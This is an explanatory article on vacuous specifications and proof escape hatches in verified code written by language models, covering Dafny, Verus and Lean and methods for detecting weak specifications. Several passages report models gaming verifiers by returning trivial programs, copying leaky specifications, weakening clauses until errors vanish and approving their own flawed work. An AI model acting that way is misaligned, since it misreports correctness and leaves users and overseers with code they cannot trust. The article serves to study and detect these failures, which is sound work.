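# Vacuous specifications and proof escape hatches in model-generated verified code

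## What a verifier certifies and what it takes on trust

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should on every possible input, whereas testing tries only some inputs. Somebody writes a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do, and a software tool checks a proof that the program meets it. Writing such proofs by hand takes far more labour than programming, so for decades very little software had them. Language models are reducing that labour. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine off-the-shelf models thousands of specifications and asked for a program and a proof each time. In the language Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

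Success there meant that the tool accepted the output and a script found no known trick in it. Acceptance alone can show very little, because the specification may be *vacuous*, meaning that it holds whatever the program does, or the proof may rest on an *escape hatch*, a documented construct that makes the tool accept a claim without proving it. Any route by which code passes verification without the intended proof is called a *proof shortcut*.

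### Preconditions, postconditions and the triple

The specification of a routine usually has two parts. Its *precondition* is what the routine may assume about its inputs when called, and its *postcondition* is what must hold when it returns. Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built into its compiler, marks them with the keywords `requires` and `ensures`. According to the beginners' guide to Dafny, the caller must prove the precondition and may then rely on the postcondition, while whoever writes the routine may rely on the precondition and must prove the postcondition.

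When Dafny checks a caller, it uses the called routine's specification and ignores its body. The guide gives the example of a method `Abs`, meant to compute absolute values, whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. Even if the body is correct, Dafny cannot prove that `Abs(3)` equals 3, because a body that always returns 0 would satisfy the same postcondition.

Logicians write the whole claim as a triple, {P} C {Q}, with precondition P, program C and postcondition Q. Hoare introduced the idea in 1969 in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, using a slightly different notation. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. This is called *partial correctness*. *Total correctness* also requires that the program finishes. Hoare pointed out that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates. His worked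 example divides x by y through repeated subtraction and has no precondition, so it also covers y = 0, where the loop subtracts zero for ever. The triple is still true in that case, because the program never produces a result that could contradict it.

### A sorting routine and its invariant

Consider a routine `Sort(a)` that returns `b`. Its full postcondition has two halves: `b` is ordered, and `b` is a rearrangement of `a`, with every value occurring exactly as often as before. Here is an honest version in Dafny, an insertion sort:

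```dafny
ghost predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(b)
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
{
  b := [];
  var n := 0;
  while n < |a|
    invariant 0 <= n <= |a|
    invariant Sorted(b)
    invariant multiset(b) == multiset(a[..n])
  {
    var k := 0;
    while k < |b| && b[k] <= a[n]
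      invariant 0 <= k <= |b|
      invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> b[i] <= a[n]
    { k := k + 1; }
    assert b == b[..k] + b[k..];
    assert a[..n+1] == a[..n] + [a[n]];
    b := b[..k] + [a[n]] + b[k..];
    n := n + 1;
  }
  assert a[..n] == a;
}
```

A multiset is a collection that ignores order but counts repetitions, so two sequences are rearrangements of each other exactly when their multisets are equal. `a[..n]` means the first `n` elements of `a`, and `|a|` means its length. There is no `requires` line, so the claim covers every finite sequence of integers, including the empty one.

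The proof depends mainly on the lines marked `invariant`. A verifier cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run, so the programmer supplies a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds on entry to the loop and that each pass through the body preserves. The outer loop's invariant is essentially that `b` is an ordered rearrangement of the first `n` elements of `a`. This holds at the start because both are empty. When the loop ends, `n` equals the length of `a`, so the invariant gives the postcondition. The three `assert` lines are hints that supply elementary facts about sequences, which the solver may not try without them. Dafny also has to prove that both loops end. For simple loops like these, it can usually find a shrinking quantity on its own, in this case the number of elements still to visit.

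### From annotated code to formulas

Dafny, Verus (for Rust programs) and SPARK (for programs in a subset of Ada) are *auto-active verifiers*, which means that the user annotates the code, and the tool turns the code and annotations into logical formulas and sends them to an automatic solver. Dafny's reference manual describes the first step as extracting a list of assertions. Each `ensures` clause yields an assertion at every return point, and each loop invariant yields one before the loop and another at the end of the loop body. Even the expression `a[n]` yields an assertion that `n` is a valid index.

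To decide whether an assertion holds at some line, one can move it upwards through the code, using the rule that F is true after the assignment `x := Y` exactly if F with Y in place of x was true before it. Take the third invariant of the outer loop. Moving it back over the last two assignments of the body gives:

```
at the end of the body:   multiset(b) == multiset(a[..n])
before  n := n + 1:       multiset(b) == multiset(a[..n+1])
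before  b := ...:         multiset(b[..k] + [a[n]] + b[k..])
                            == multiset(a[..n+1])
```

No program statements remain, so the rest is pure logic. The last line follows from `multiset(b) == multiset(a[..n])`, which held when the pass began, and the bounds on `n` and `k`, because each side of the equality has gained one copy of `a[n]`. An implication of this kind is called a *verification condition*, and the program meets its specification if all of its verification conditions are true.

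Dafny passes these conditions through an intermediate tool named Boogie to an SMT solver, typically Z3, which searches for values that make a formula true. Dafny gives the solver the negation of each condition, so "unsatisfiable" means that no counterexample exists and the condition holds. If the solver gives up or runs out of time, Dafny reports an error, even though the program may be correct. Such a false alarm wastes effort but is otherwise harmless. People rely on acceptance, which is only as trustworthy as the left-hand side of the implication, because a false premise implies anything.

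*AutoVerus* (2024), which describes a system that uses language models to write proofs for Rust code, notes that Verus adds no run-time checks and can erase all annotations after verification to give back the original program. This is good for speed, but if the proof was empty, nothing from it remains in the running program that might catch the mistake.

### Elaborator and kernel

Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are *proof assistants*, in which users build proofs step by step. In Lean, `sort` would be an ordinary function, and its specification a separate theorem about it:

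```lean
theorem sort_spec (a : List Int) :
    (sort a).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort a).Perm a := ...
```

The statement has the same two halves as before, and a proof replaces the dots. In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type, just as "integer" is a type in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is a term (an expression) of that type. Few users write these terms out. Most write *tactics*, short commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify". The *elaborator*, which translates what the user writes, runs the tactics and produces a term in a much simpler core language. It then passes the term to the *kernel*, a small program that checks whether the term's type matches the statement.

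A small kernel means that most of a proof assistant's code doesn't have to be trusted. The Lean manual explains that bugs in tactics, which can be long and complicated, do not threaten soundness because the kernel checks every term they produce. The Rocq manual calls this principle the de Bruijn criterion: the trusted code should be small and well delimited, even if the system around it is far more complex. Isabelle applies the principle differently, by allowing only a fixed set of basic inference functions in its kernel to create theorems. Both designs can still fail. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a chapter of a 2026 university course book, notes that one wrong inference function breaks a kernel like Isabelle's, a wrong checker breaks one like Lean's, and inconsistent axioms break both.

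Although the elaborator is called untrusted and cannot make the kernel accept a bad proof, it does decide what the source text means. According to the Lean manual's page on validating proofs, the double tick beside a finished theorem indicates that Lean has elaborated the statement using the syntax in force in that file and its imports, and that the kernel has accepted a proof of the elaborated statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms declared there. A reader of the source sees the text but not its translation. *Requirements on the use of Coq in the context of Common Criteria evaluations*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes the same gap in Coq, where some commands, such as those that add new notation, change how the system interprets later input but never reach the type-checker. The Lean manual therefore separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid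 proof, which the kernel settles, from the question of what the theorem states, which it does not.

### The claim in full, and how it empties

"Verified" is short for "from assumptions A, program C meets specification S, according to checker K." The assumptions are everything the proof may use without proving it, including the axioms of the logic, the routine's own precondition, and statements about outside code. Verified programs usually call unverified ones, and Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* shows how a programmer can make Verus assume the specification of an unverified function, and warns that a wrong specification can subvert Verus' guarantees. When unverified code calls a verified function, Verus cannot make the caller respect the function's precondition.

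The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the verified result to hold in practice: the assumptions, the checker, and usually the compiler and hardware. Dafny's checker includes the translation into formulas, Boogie and the solver, which together contain far more code than a proof assistant's kernel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good model for declaring a trusted base. In it, the developers of this small operating-system core list what their proof leaves out. They assume, among other things, that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as specified. On some processors a further proof covers the compiled program, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and their prover correct, but they think these assumptions are the least likely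 to fail, and advise anyone worried about the proof to consider the assembly code and hardware first.

That advice comes from people who wanted a true proof. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which set out to mislead the user or exploit the system. It places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. This classification determines how carefully to check a proof and implies nothing about what any given model intends. But it changes the seL4 ranking, because a checker flaw that no honest author would stumble on is a real concern when the author may be searching for one.

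A user of `Sort` wants to conclude that the program, when it runs, returns a sorted copy of its input. K's acceptance supports that conclusion only if several conditions hold. If K ran and is correct, S follows from A. If everything in A is true, C meets S. If C returns, its result satisfies the postcondition. If S is the specification that the user asked for, and it captures the task, the result is a sorted copy. Any of these conditions can fail, and A can fail either by containing an unproved claim or by contradicting itself.

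| What goes wrong | What it could look like for `Sort` |
|---|---|
| S is weak | The postcondition demands order but not rearrangement, and the program returns an empty sequence |
| Someone replaced S | The file that passes contains an easier statement than the one the user posed |
| A contains an unproved claim | A helper lemma states, without proof, that `b` is a rearrangement of `a` |
| A is contradictory | The precondition is one that no input can satisfy, so any body passes |
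| C never returns | The body loops for ever, and partial correctness demands nothing of it |
| K was bypassed or is wrong | A setting switches the check off for `Sort`, or a bug in K lets a false proof through |

Checking fails only when K is bypassed or faulty. In all the other cases, the tool works as designed and the statement "from A, C meets S" is true, but the user needed a different statement, so improving the checker would not help.

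### Who writes which part

When a language model produces verified code, the shortcuts available to it depend on which parts it writes: the specification, the code or the proof. In AutoVerus, the specification and code already exist, and the model writes only the proof. If somebody checks that the model left the specification and code unchanged, it can't cheat by altering them, but it can still add an unproved assumption or find a way around the proof checker.

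In the task that Bursuc and colleagues call *vericoding*, people supply the specification and the model writes both the code and the proof, so the code need not do more than the specification requires. To keep the specification fixed, the researchers inserted the model's text into marked holes in a template. They read a random sample of the successful outputs, five for each combination of language and data source, and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from their originals. Some models returned trivial programs where the specification was too weak. It is hard to call that cheating, since the programs met their specifications.

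Other benchmarks, including CLEVER and VERINA, also ask the model to write the specification from an informal description. This opens every route in the table, because the model helps decide what its own program must satisfy. Keeping the specification under human control closes some of those routes, but it takes more reading than one might expect. The Dafny guide says that annotations are shorter than the code they describe, which is true of examples the size of `Abs` but less so of serious programs. In *Verus* (2023), a doubly linked list has 116 lines of specification for 151 lines of executable code, and a reader–writer lock has 200 for 145.

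Developers can also train a model against a verifier, using reinforcement learning to reward the model whenever the verifier accepts its output. Unless they add further checks, a proof shortcut that the verifier accepts gets the same reward as a real proof.

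## Specifications too weak to constrain the program

How much a specification leaves open is a matter of degree, and there is an exact way to compare two specifications in this respect.

### Strength as an ordering

Specification S1 is *stronger* than S2 if every program that meets S1 also meets S2. When the two share a precondition, S1 is stronger whenever its postcondition implies S2's, because it allows only outputs that S2 also allows. But a program has to meet the postcondition only on inputs that satisfy the precondition, so narrowing the precondition weakens the specification. If the precondition of `Sort` admitted only sequences of length one, a program that returned its input unchanged would meet the full postcondition.

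Specifications range in strength from `ensures true`, which every output satisfies, to `ensures false`, which no program that returns can meet. A *complete* specification lies between them and allows exactly the outputs that the task allows. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) explains that a correct program may fail to verify against a specification that is too strong, while a verifier may certify an incorrect program against one that is too weak. Verification therefore tends to fail with an error message when the specification is too strong and to succeed when it is too weak.

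Some specifications are not comparable. For example, neither "`b` is ordered" nor "`b` is a rearrangement of `a`" implies the other. Whether one specification implies another depends on their meaning, not their wording. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for generated postconditions, notes that many differently written postconditions can express the same property, so comparing a specification's text with a reference answer is a poor way to judge it.

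### Weakening `Sort` in stages

Suppose the postcondition of `Sort` requires only order. Dafny then accepts this:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(b)
{
  b := [];
}
```

`Sorted` is a claim about every pair of positions in `b`, so a program that always returns an empty sequence satisfies it. Adding `ensures |b| == |a|` excludes this program, but a body that fills `b` with the right number of zeros still passes, because no zero is greater than another. Also requiring `a` and `b` to contain the same values excludes the zeros for most inputs, but not a program that returns the right values in the wrong quantities. The rearrangement clause, `multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, excludes all of these programs and makes the length clause redundant.

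| Postcondition | An output it allows for the input [2, 1, 1] |
|---|---|
| `true` | [7] |
| `b` is ordered | [] |
| `b` is ordered and as long as `a` | [0, 0, 0] |
| The same, and `b` contains the same values as `a` | [1, 2, 2] |
| `b` is ordered and a rearrangement of `a` | [1, 1, 2] and nothing else |

The rearrangement clause is not enough by itself either, since `b := a` satisfies it. With both clauses, each input has exactly one permitted output, so any program that Dafny accepts must sort. The program may be very slow, for example by trying every permutation, because the specification does not limit running time.

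A weak postcondition causes problems even when the code is correct. Suppose somebody writes the insertion sort from before but declares only `ensures Sorted(b)`. As with `Abs`, the problem appears in the calling code. If the caller searches `b` for 5 and doesn't find it, the verifier can't prove that 5 was missing from `a`. This failure would expose the gap in a larger verified program, but a stand-alone exercise has no caller where it could occur.

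Published specifications have the same gaps. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a Dafny postcondition that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two arrays. It requires that every element of the result occur in both arrays and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes this by also requiring every common element to be in the result. Bursuc and colleagues show a specification for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers, that constrains only the length of the output. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean that used AI agents, records 80 problems in reference specifications. In one, a missing count constraint lets a program drop duplicates. In another, missing parentheses allow a routine meant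 to swap upper and lower case to return its input unchanged.

### Vacuous, weak and leaky

A vacuous specification, which every program passes, can look like a real requirement. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example `assert len(intervals) >= 0`, which is true of any list. A specification is *weak* if some useless programs pass it, even if others fail. For example, requiring only that a sorting function's output `b` is ordered is weak but not vacuous, since it excludes returning an unsorted input unchanged. Every vacuous specification is weak, but most weak ones are not vacuous, so a search for `ensures true` will miss them.

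A *leaky* specification contains the answer as a function that the program can call:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures b == SortFn(a)
{
  b := SortFn(a);
}
```

If `SortFn` sorts correctly, this specification is complete and the program is correct. But the proof is trivial, and the result is no evidence that the model can write a sorting routine. Leakage is therefore mainly a problem for benchmarks and training tasks. It does not matter to someone who only wants a sorted list, as long as `SortFn` sorts correctly, which the proof above does not establish.

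*CLEVER* (2025), a Lean benchmark, illustrates leakage with a problem from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. When the specification was executable Lean code, GPT-4o copied its logic into the implementation and easily proved the two equal. The benchmark therefore uses *non-computable* specifications, which state logical conditions on the result and cannot be run. According to *WybeCoder* (2026), which describes a system for generating verified imperative code, this is only a partial remedy. CLEVER's specification of the Fibonacci numbers defines a relation between inputs and outputs rule by rule, and those rules are easy to turn back into a recursive function. Similarly, marking `SortFn` as `ghost` in Dafny stops compiled code from calling it, but a model can still copy its body.

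### Cases that strain the definitions

Some specifications require only *memory safety*, for example that a program never reads outside its arrays. Such a specification is weak for sorting, because `Sort` can meet it by returning an empty sequence. It is still useful, because out-of-range accesses cause crashes and security holes, and it is not vacuous, because a program with a bad index does not satisfy it. Dafny checks every index regardless of the postcondition, so verifying a method with the vacuous postcondition `ensures true` still establishes that its indices are in range. Whether a specification is weak also depends on the task, and memory safety is a complete specification if the only aim is to rule out bad indices.

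A postcondition can also miss errors because it restates the code. Suppose a sorting routine wrongly drops duplicates, and a model writes a postcondition describing exactly what the routine does. That postcondition is as strong as possible, since it allows only one output per input, and it is not vacuous, since other programs would fail it. But it requires the wrong output when the input has duplicates. If a specification is accurately derived from the code, checking the code against it will succeed whatever the code does. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) gave models finished Java methods and asked for specifications, after renaming every class to `Solution` and every method to `solve()` so that the names gave no hint of the purpose. A specification written under those conditions can document the code and help to detect later changes, but it can't show that the code does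 what its author wanted. Restating the code is harmless when the formula is itself the requirement, as with absolute value, or when somebody compares a fast routine with a simple one that they already trust.

In the last case, a specification covers one property among several. A Lean library might prove in one theorem that `sort` returns an ordered list and in another that it returns a rearrangement of its input. Each theorem is weak by itself, but together they fully specify the function. A check that looks at one theorem at a time will therefore raise false alarms. The opposite mistake is to call `sort` verified when the library has only the first theorem.

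### What models write when the specification is theirs

In the preprint *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a specification, code and proof from an English description. They collected 60 programming-contest problems (NL2VC-60) and spent about 350 person-hours writing verified Dafny solutions. They then tested seven open-weight models on 11 of the problems, giving them the description alone, the description with a method signature, or up to ten rounds of error messages from Dafny. Gemma 4-31B produced accepted programs for 10 of the 11 problems when given error messages but no signature, and GPT-OSS-120B did so for 9 when given both.

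Erfan and colleagues use the term *vacuous verification* for both trivial and weak specifications that pass the verifier without solving the problem. To detect it, they ran accepted programs on contest test cases from the website uDebug. They report "several instances" of weak specifications, including programs that returned a constant, but give no count, so the study is evidence that the failure occurs but not of how often. The tests also check only the program, so a correct sorting routine with the postcondition `ensures true` would pass all of them. They say they also read the accepted methods to check for strong postconditions, but they give no figures for that either.

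*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of specification quality. The researchers tested nine models with seven verification tools on 154 tasks from the VerifyThis competition, in which human experts specify and verify programs. The best model, o3-mini, passed 3.6% of the time at the first attempt and 9.4% after four rounds of feedback. A pass meant only that the tool reported no errors. The researchers then asked each model whether its own accepted specification matched the task, and on average the answer was yes for 43% of the accepted solutions. The gap between passing and matching the task was widest in places where the pass rate suggested progress. After feedback, GPT-4o passed 13% of the tasks in Verus but judged that none of those specifications matched the task.

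A model's assessment of its own work is weak evidence. Deng and colleagues inspected a subset by hand and found most models honest except o3-mini, which had the highest pass rate and one of the highest rates of approving its own work. Agarwal and colleagues later asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 specifications that it had written and that concrete tests had shown to be wrong, and it approved 49 of them.

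In the most direct measurement so far of whether models can write specifications, Agarwal and colleagues gave agents 581 contest problems and asked only for a precondition and postcondition in Verus. They then ran each specification on hidden examples, some that it should accept and some that it should reject. Many of the examples to reject came from contestants' attempts to break each other's programs. The best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, and the agents using the two other proprietary models got 57.8% and 51.1%.

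GPT-5.3-Codex scored 58%, but would have scored 77% if only the examples a specification should accept had counted. The difference comes from specifications that accept everything they should but also accept examples they should reject. Some have postconditions that are too weak, such as one for binary search that allows any position of the value when the task asks for the first. Others have preconditions that admit invalid inputs, which makes the specification more demanding rather than weaker. The agents had little chance to notice either fault because the sample tests they could run contained only examples to accept. The failures did not come mainly from misunderstanding the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote wrong specifications for 187 problems with a single right answer per input, but it solved 153 of them when asked for ordinary Python code.

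Misu and colleagues ran a larger study on 782 Java methods, using six models and eleven prompts, with two older tools for comparison. Of the 14,936 specifications that the verifier accepted, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of those were the original method with no annotation. The share without a postcondition depended heavily on the prompting system. It was about a third with two of the three systems and only 2.6% with the other. Some of the postconditions were also too weak. For a method that swaps the case of a letter, one accepted specification required only that lower-case input give some capital letter, so a method that always returned "A" would have met it. In the researchers' tests, 35.6% of the accepted specifications held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. That figure is approximate, since the tests agreed with human raters on 67 of 100 specifications.

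Houdini, an older tool, shows why acceptance favours weak specifications. It starts with many candidate annotations from templates and deletes each one that the verifier refutes until the rest pass. On the smaller of the two benchmarks, the verifier accepted 94% of the methods with Houdini's annotations, against 68% for the best combination of model and prompt. A model that revises its specification after each error message can also weaken it, because deleting a clause that it can't prove often removes the error. Even a capable model doesn't reliably write specifications of the right strength. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote postconditions of different strengths for the same method in separate attempts. The verifier accepted the method every time, and only tests of the specifications revealed the faults.

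### The case for partial specifications

An engineer may object that partial specifications are normal practice, since complete ones take a lot of work and for many programs nobody can write one. Lahiri places specifications on a spectrum, from single tests through contracts to complete descriptions from which a tool can generate the code, and argues that even those requiring the least effort are worth writing. He cites an experiment in which partial postconditions written by a model caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. In a small study with 15 professional developers, approving or rejecting a few generated tests raised the rate at which they correctly judged AI-written code from 40% to 84%.

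The objection is right about the specifications, and people who reply to it usually concede this. The mistake is to report a partial result as full correctness. "Dafny proved that `Sort` returns an ordered sequence" is true even if `Sort` always returns an empty sequence, but a reader can see that the sentence doesn't say whether the output keeps the input's elements. "`Sort` is verified" encourages the reader to assume that it does. A benchmark score that counts accepted programs encourages the same kind of assumption, unless someone has checked the specifications.

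Even when reported accurately, a partial specification gives less assurance about code written by a model than about code written by a person. Partial specifications have traditionally relied on the programmer to write the intended program. A person who proves only that the output is ordered has nearly always written a sorting routine anyway, and the proof guards against slips. Assuming the same of a model requires separate evidence, particularly if its training rewarded passing the verifier.

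## Tests that expose a vacuous specification

A weak specification causes no error message, so someone has to look for it. Several tests do this mechanically, using only the program, the specification and the verifier. Most of them make a change that should affect verification, then check whether the verifier still accepts the result.

### Vacuity in model checking

Hardware engineers had this problem before programmers did. In *model checking*, a tool explores every reachable state of a finite system, such as a circuit, to decide whether a formula about its behaviour over time is true. The tool returns a counterexample if the formula is false, but most tools report only that it holds if it is true, as Kupferman and Vardi note in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, so the engineer can't see why.

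Take the requirement that every request is eventually answered:

```
G (request -> F answered)
```

G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". A system that never produces a request satisfies the formula. A formula passes *vacuously* if some part of it can be replaced by anything without changing the result. Beer and colleagues introduced a test for this in 1997, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to a much wider class of formulas in 1999.

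Only the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy needs to be tested. For `answered` that is `false`, because the formula is harder to satisfy when there are fewer answers. The formula then means "there is never a request", and if the system satisfies that too, answers had nothing to do with the original result. For `request` the hardest replacement is `true`, which gives "there is always another answer to come". A system that sends answers on a timer would satisfy this whether or not anyone had asked for them. Testing each part of the formula takes one more run of the model checker.

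The test also applies to `Sort`. Replacing the comparison `b[i] <= b[j]` in `Sorted(b)` with `false` changes the postcondition to "`b` has fewer than two elements". Dafny still accepts the program that returns an empty sequence, because that sequence has no pairs, just as the idle system has no requests, so the test flags this program. Under the new postcondition, Dafny rejects insertion sort and the program that fills `b` with zeros, so the test flags neither, even though all three programs have the same weak specification. The test also misses tautologies such as `|b| >= 0`. Replacing that formula with `false` changes the result, so the formula is not vacuous by this definition.

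Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers regard only some of the vacuities found in real designs as problems. They also note that some definitions of vacuity require slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest.

### Coverage from unsatisfiable cores

Another test keeps the formula and varies the system. If part of a program could change arbitrarily and the program would still verify, the specification does not *cover* that part. Checking this by changing the program would require a new proof for each change. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, extract similar information from the proof that Dafny attempts anyway.

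Besides the assertions that the solver must prove, Dafny's formulas contain assumptions that it may use. An assignment such as `b := []` becomes an assumption about a new copy of `b`. Tomb and Joshi give each assertion and assumption a label L and a new true-or-false variable `v_L`, and build the formula as follows, where Q stands for everything that remains to be proved:

```
assert P   gives   (v_L and P) and Q
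assume P   gives   (v_L implies P) implies Q
```

When every `v_L` is true, these are the usual formulas. The solver receives each `v_L` as a separate named fact, along with the negated formula. When the proof succeeds, the solver can return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the named facts that is enough to contradict the negated formula. Elements whose labels appear in the core are covered.

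What a missing label reveals depends on the element:

- If an assumption is missing, the solver proved everything without it. A precondition that nobody needs shows up in this way.
- If an assertion is missing, the solver did not even need `v_L` to prove it. This happens when the assumptions leading up to it contradict each other, so the proof is vacuous.
- If an assignment is missing, either the program never reaches it or it affects nothing that the specification constrains.

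Tomb and Joshi illustrate this with a binary search that requires a sorted sequence but has no postcondition. Dafny then proves little more than that the indices are in range. The proof covers the line that computes the midpoint but not the two `return` statements, and Dafny warns that the sortedness precondition is unnecessary.

For insertion sort with `ensures true`, and no invariants beyond those that keep the indices in range, the assignments to `b` should be uncovered in the same way. With `ensures Sorted(b)`, every assignment helps prove that `b` is sorted or that the loops terminate, so coverage is complete even though the rearrangement clause is missing. Even the program `b := []` has full coverage, because a different value might not be sorted. Coverage is better at exposing a narrowed precondition. If somebody adds `requires |a| == 1` to the correct insertion sort, Dafny should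 report it as unnecessary because the proof doesn't depend on it.

Tomb and Joshi, who work at Amazon, ran the analysis on four Dafny code bases with almost 23,000 proof goals. The mean time per query rose by between 20% and 73%, but the median changed by between −4% and 6%, because a few very hard queries account for most of the added time. Coverage tracking also makes proofs more fragile, with failures rising from 6 to 28 across the four projects.

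The analysis produced 707 warnings, about three quarters of them for redundant assumptions or assertions. The most serious finding was an inconsistency in the background axioms that Dafny adds to every program. It caused 69 warnings, and Dafny's developers have since fixed it. An older method of finding contradictions inserts `assert false` throughout the code. On the one project where the two methods could be compared, it gave 2,897 warnings and coverage gave 78. Coverage can miss real gaps, because a solver's core may include facts that the proof didn't need. Dafny highlights unconstrained code in the source instead of issuing a warning, so someone has to inspect the source to find it.

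### Trivial programs and mutants

A more direct test is to write a useless program and see whether it verifies. For `Sort`, the obvious candidates are the programs already described, which return an empty sequence, the input unchanged, or the right number of zeros. All three fail to verify against a postcondition that requires order, the right length and the same set of values, so they don't reveal that it still allows a value to appear the wrong number of times.

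Such a probe would have caught a real case in the vericoding benchmark. Bursuc and colleagues show a Lean specification that was meant to require a sorted list without duplicates. Its main condition is that, for every x, x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs once in the result. An empty result satisfies this condition because both sides are false for every x, and a model returned the empty list.

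Some filters take less compute and inspect only the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes one for Dafny that requires at least one `ensures` clause to mention a predicate or function declared in the specification. The filter takes under ten milliseconds per component and rejects a postcondition such as `result >= 0`. It would accept `ensures Sorted(b)` but reject the rearrangement clause on its own, because that clause mentions no declared predicate, even though it constrains `b` much more. *P³* (2026) applies a semantic filter to Lean specifications, with a language model as reviewer. One of its rules rejects specifications that trivial tactics can prove.

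In *mutation testing*, a tool makes one small change to the real program, such as deleting a statement or swapping an operator, and runs the verifier on the result, called a mutant. If the mutant verifies, the specification may be too weak to rule out the change. Fonseca and colleagues did this by hand to IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. They disabled the code that discards repeated requests, and the system still verified because its specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once.

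Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) automated the process in *MutDafny*, using 40 kinds of change taken from mutation tools for other languages and from bug fixes in public Dafny projects. They applied it to 794 programs, examined 284 surviving mutants by hand, and found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code.

A surviving mutant does not prove that the specification is weak, because the mutation may not have changed the program's output. In insertion sort, replacing `b[k] <= a[n]` with `b[k] < a[n]` puts each new element before its equals rather than after them, but the output is the same. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by running both programs on generated inputs until the outputs differ. The mutant and the input form a certificate of weakness that anyone can recheck with Dafny. In one example, a method computes how many rungs to add to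 a ladder, and its postcondition requires only `result >= 0`. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462, while a mutant that also verifies returns 0.

For `Sort`, whether a mutation exposes a weak postcondition depends on the loop invariants. Suppose the postcondition is `Sorted(b)`, and the mutation deletes the line that inserts `a[n]` into `b`. The mutant returns an empty sequence and verifies, which exposes the weakness. But if the loop keeps its original multiset invariant, that invariant fails, so Dafny rejects the mutant and the test misses the weak postcondition.

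A verifier can also reject a mutant that meets the specification. Suppose the postcondition covers only order and length. A mutant that inserts 0 instead of `a[n]` returns only zeros, which meets this postcondition. Dafny still rejects it, because no invariant states that `b` contains only zeros, so the proof of order fails. A high rate of rejected mutants is therefore only rough evidence of a strong specification.

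### The equivalence score

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, test the specification without guessing at wrong programs. Ordinary verification shows that the code meets the specification. Their *equivalence score* adds the converse, that the specification allows nothing except what the code returns. For the order-only version of `Sort`, the extra check looks like this:

```dafny
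method CheckSort(a: seq<int>) {
  var b: seq<int> := *;
  assume Sorted(b);
  var c := Sort(a);
  assert b == c;
}
```

The star gives `b` an arbitrary value, and the `assume` line restricts it to outputs that the postcondition allows. Dafny ignores the body of a called method, so it can assume only that `c` meets the same postcondition. The final assertion therefore holds only if the postcondition allows a single output per input. Here it fails because `b` could be `[]` and `c` could be `[5]`. The assertion fails for every weakened postcondition of `Sort`, including the one that the trivial programs did not expose. Silva and colleagues use a variant that calls the method twice on the same input and requires equal results.

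But the check can also fail for a specification that does determine the output. With both clauses of `Sort`, Dafny has to prove that two ordered sequences with the same multiset are equal. The proof is by induction. Both sequences must begin with the smallest element, and removing it from each leaves two shorter ordered sequences that still have the same multiset. Dafny is unlikely to find this proof without help, so someone has to supply it as a lemma. In the table below, the starting program is insertion sort with only the invariants that each postcondition needs.

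| Postcondition | Coverage | Trivial programs | One-step mutants | Equivalence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Ordered | Missed | Caught by `[]` | Caught by deleting the insertion | Caught |
| Ordered, right length | Missed | Caught by zeros | Probably missed | Caught |
| The same, with the same values | Missed | Missed | Probably missed | Caught |
| Ordered and a rearrangement | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm without a lemma |

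Zeng and colleagues ran the check on older benchmarks whose specifications had served as reference answers. The pass rate was 76% for DafnySynthesis, 61% for CloverBench, and 43% for DafnyBench, which was not designed for complete specifications. Some of the failures were probably false alarms. In one published example, a method swaps the first and last elements of an array, and the proposed repair is a clause requiring the array's length to stay the same. Dafny arrays can't change length, so the clause excludes no program.

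Silva and colleagues' certificates are better evidence because each weak verdict comes with a program and an input. The researchers certified 3,910 methods from DafnySynthesis and VeriEquivBench, 91% of them automatically. Human annotators or language models had supplied the labels in the two benchmarks. Among single-method files in VeriEquivBench, 70% of the specifications labelled strong proved to be weak.

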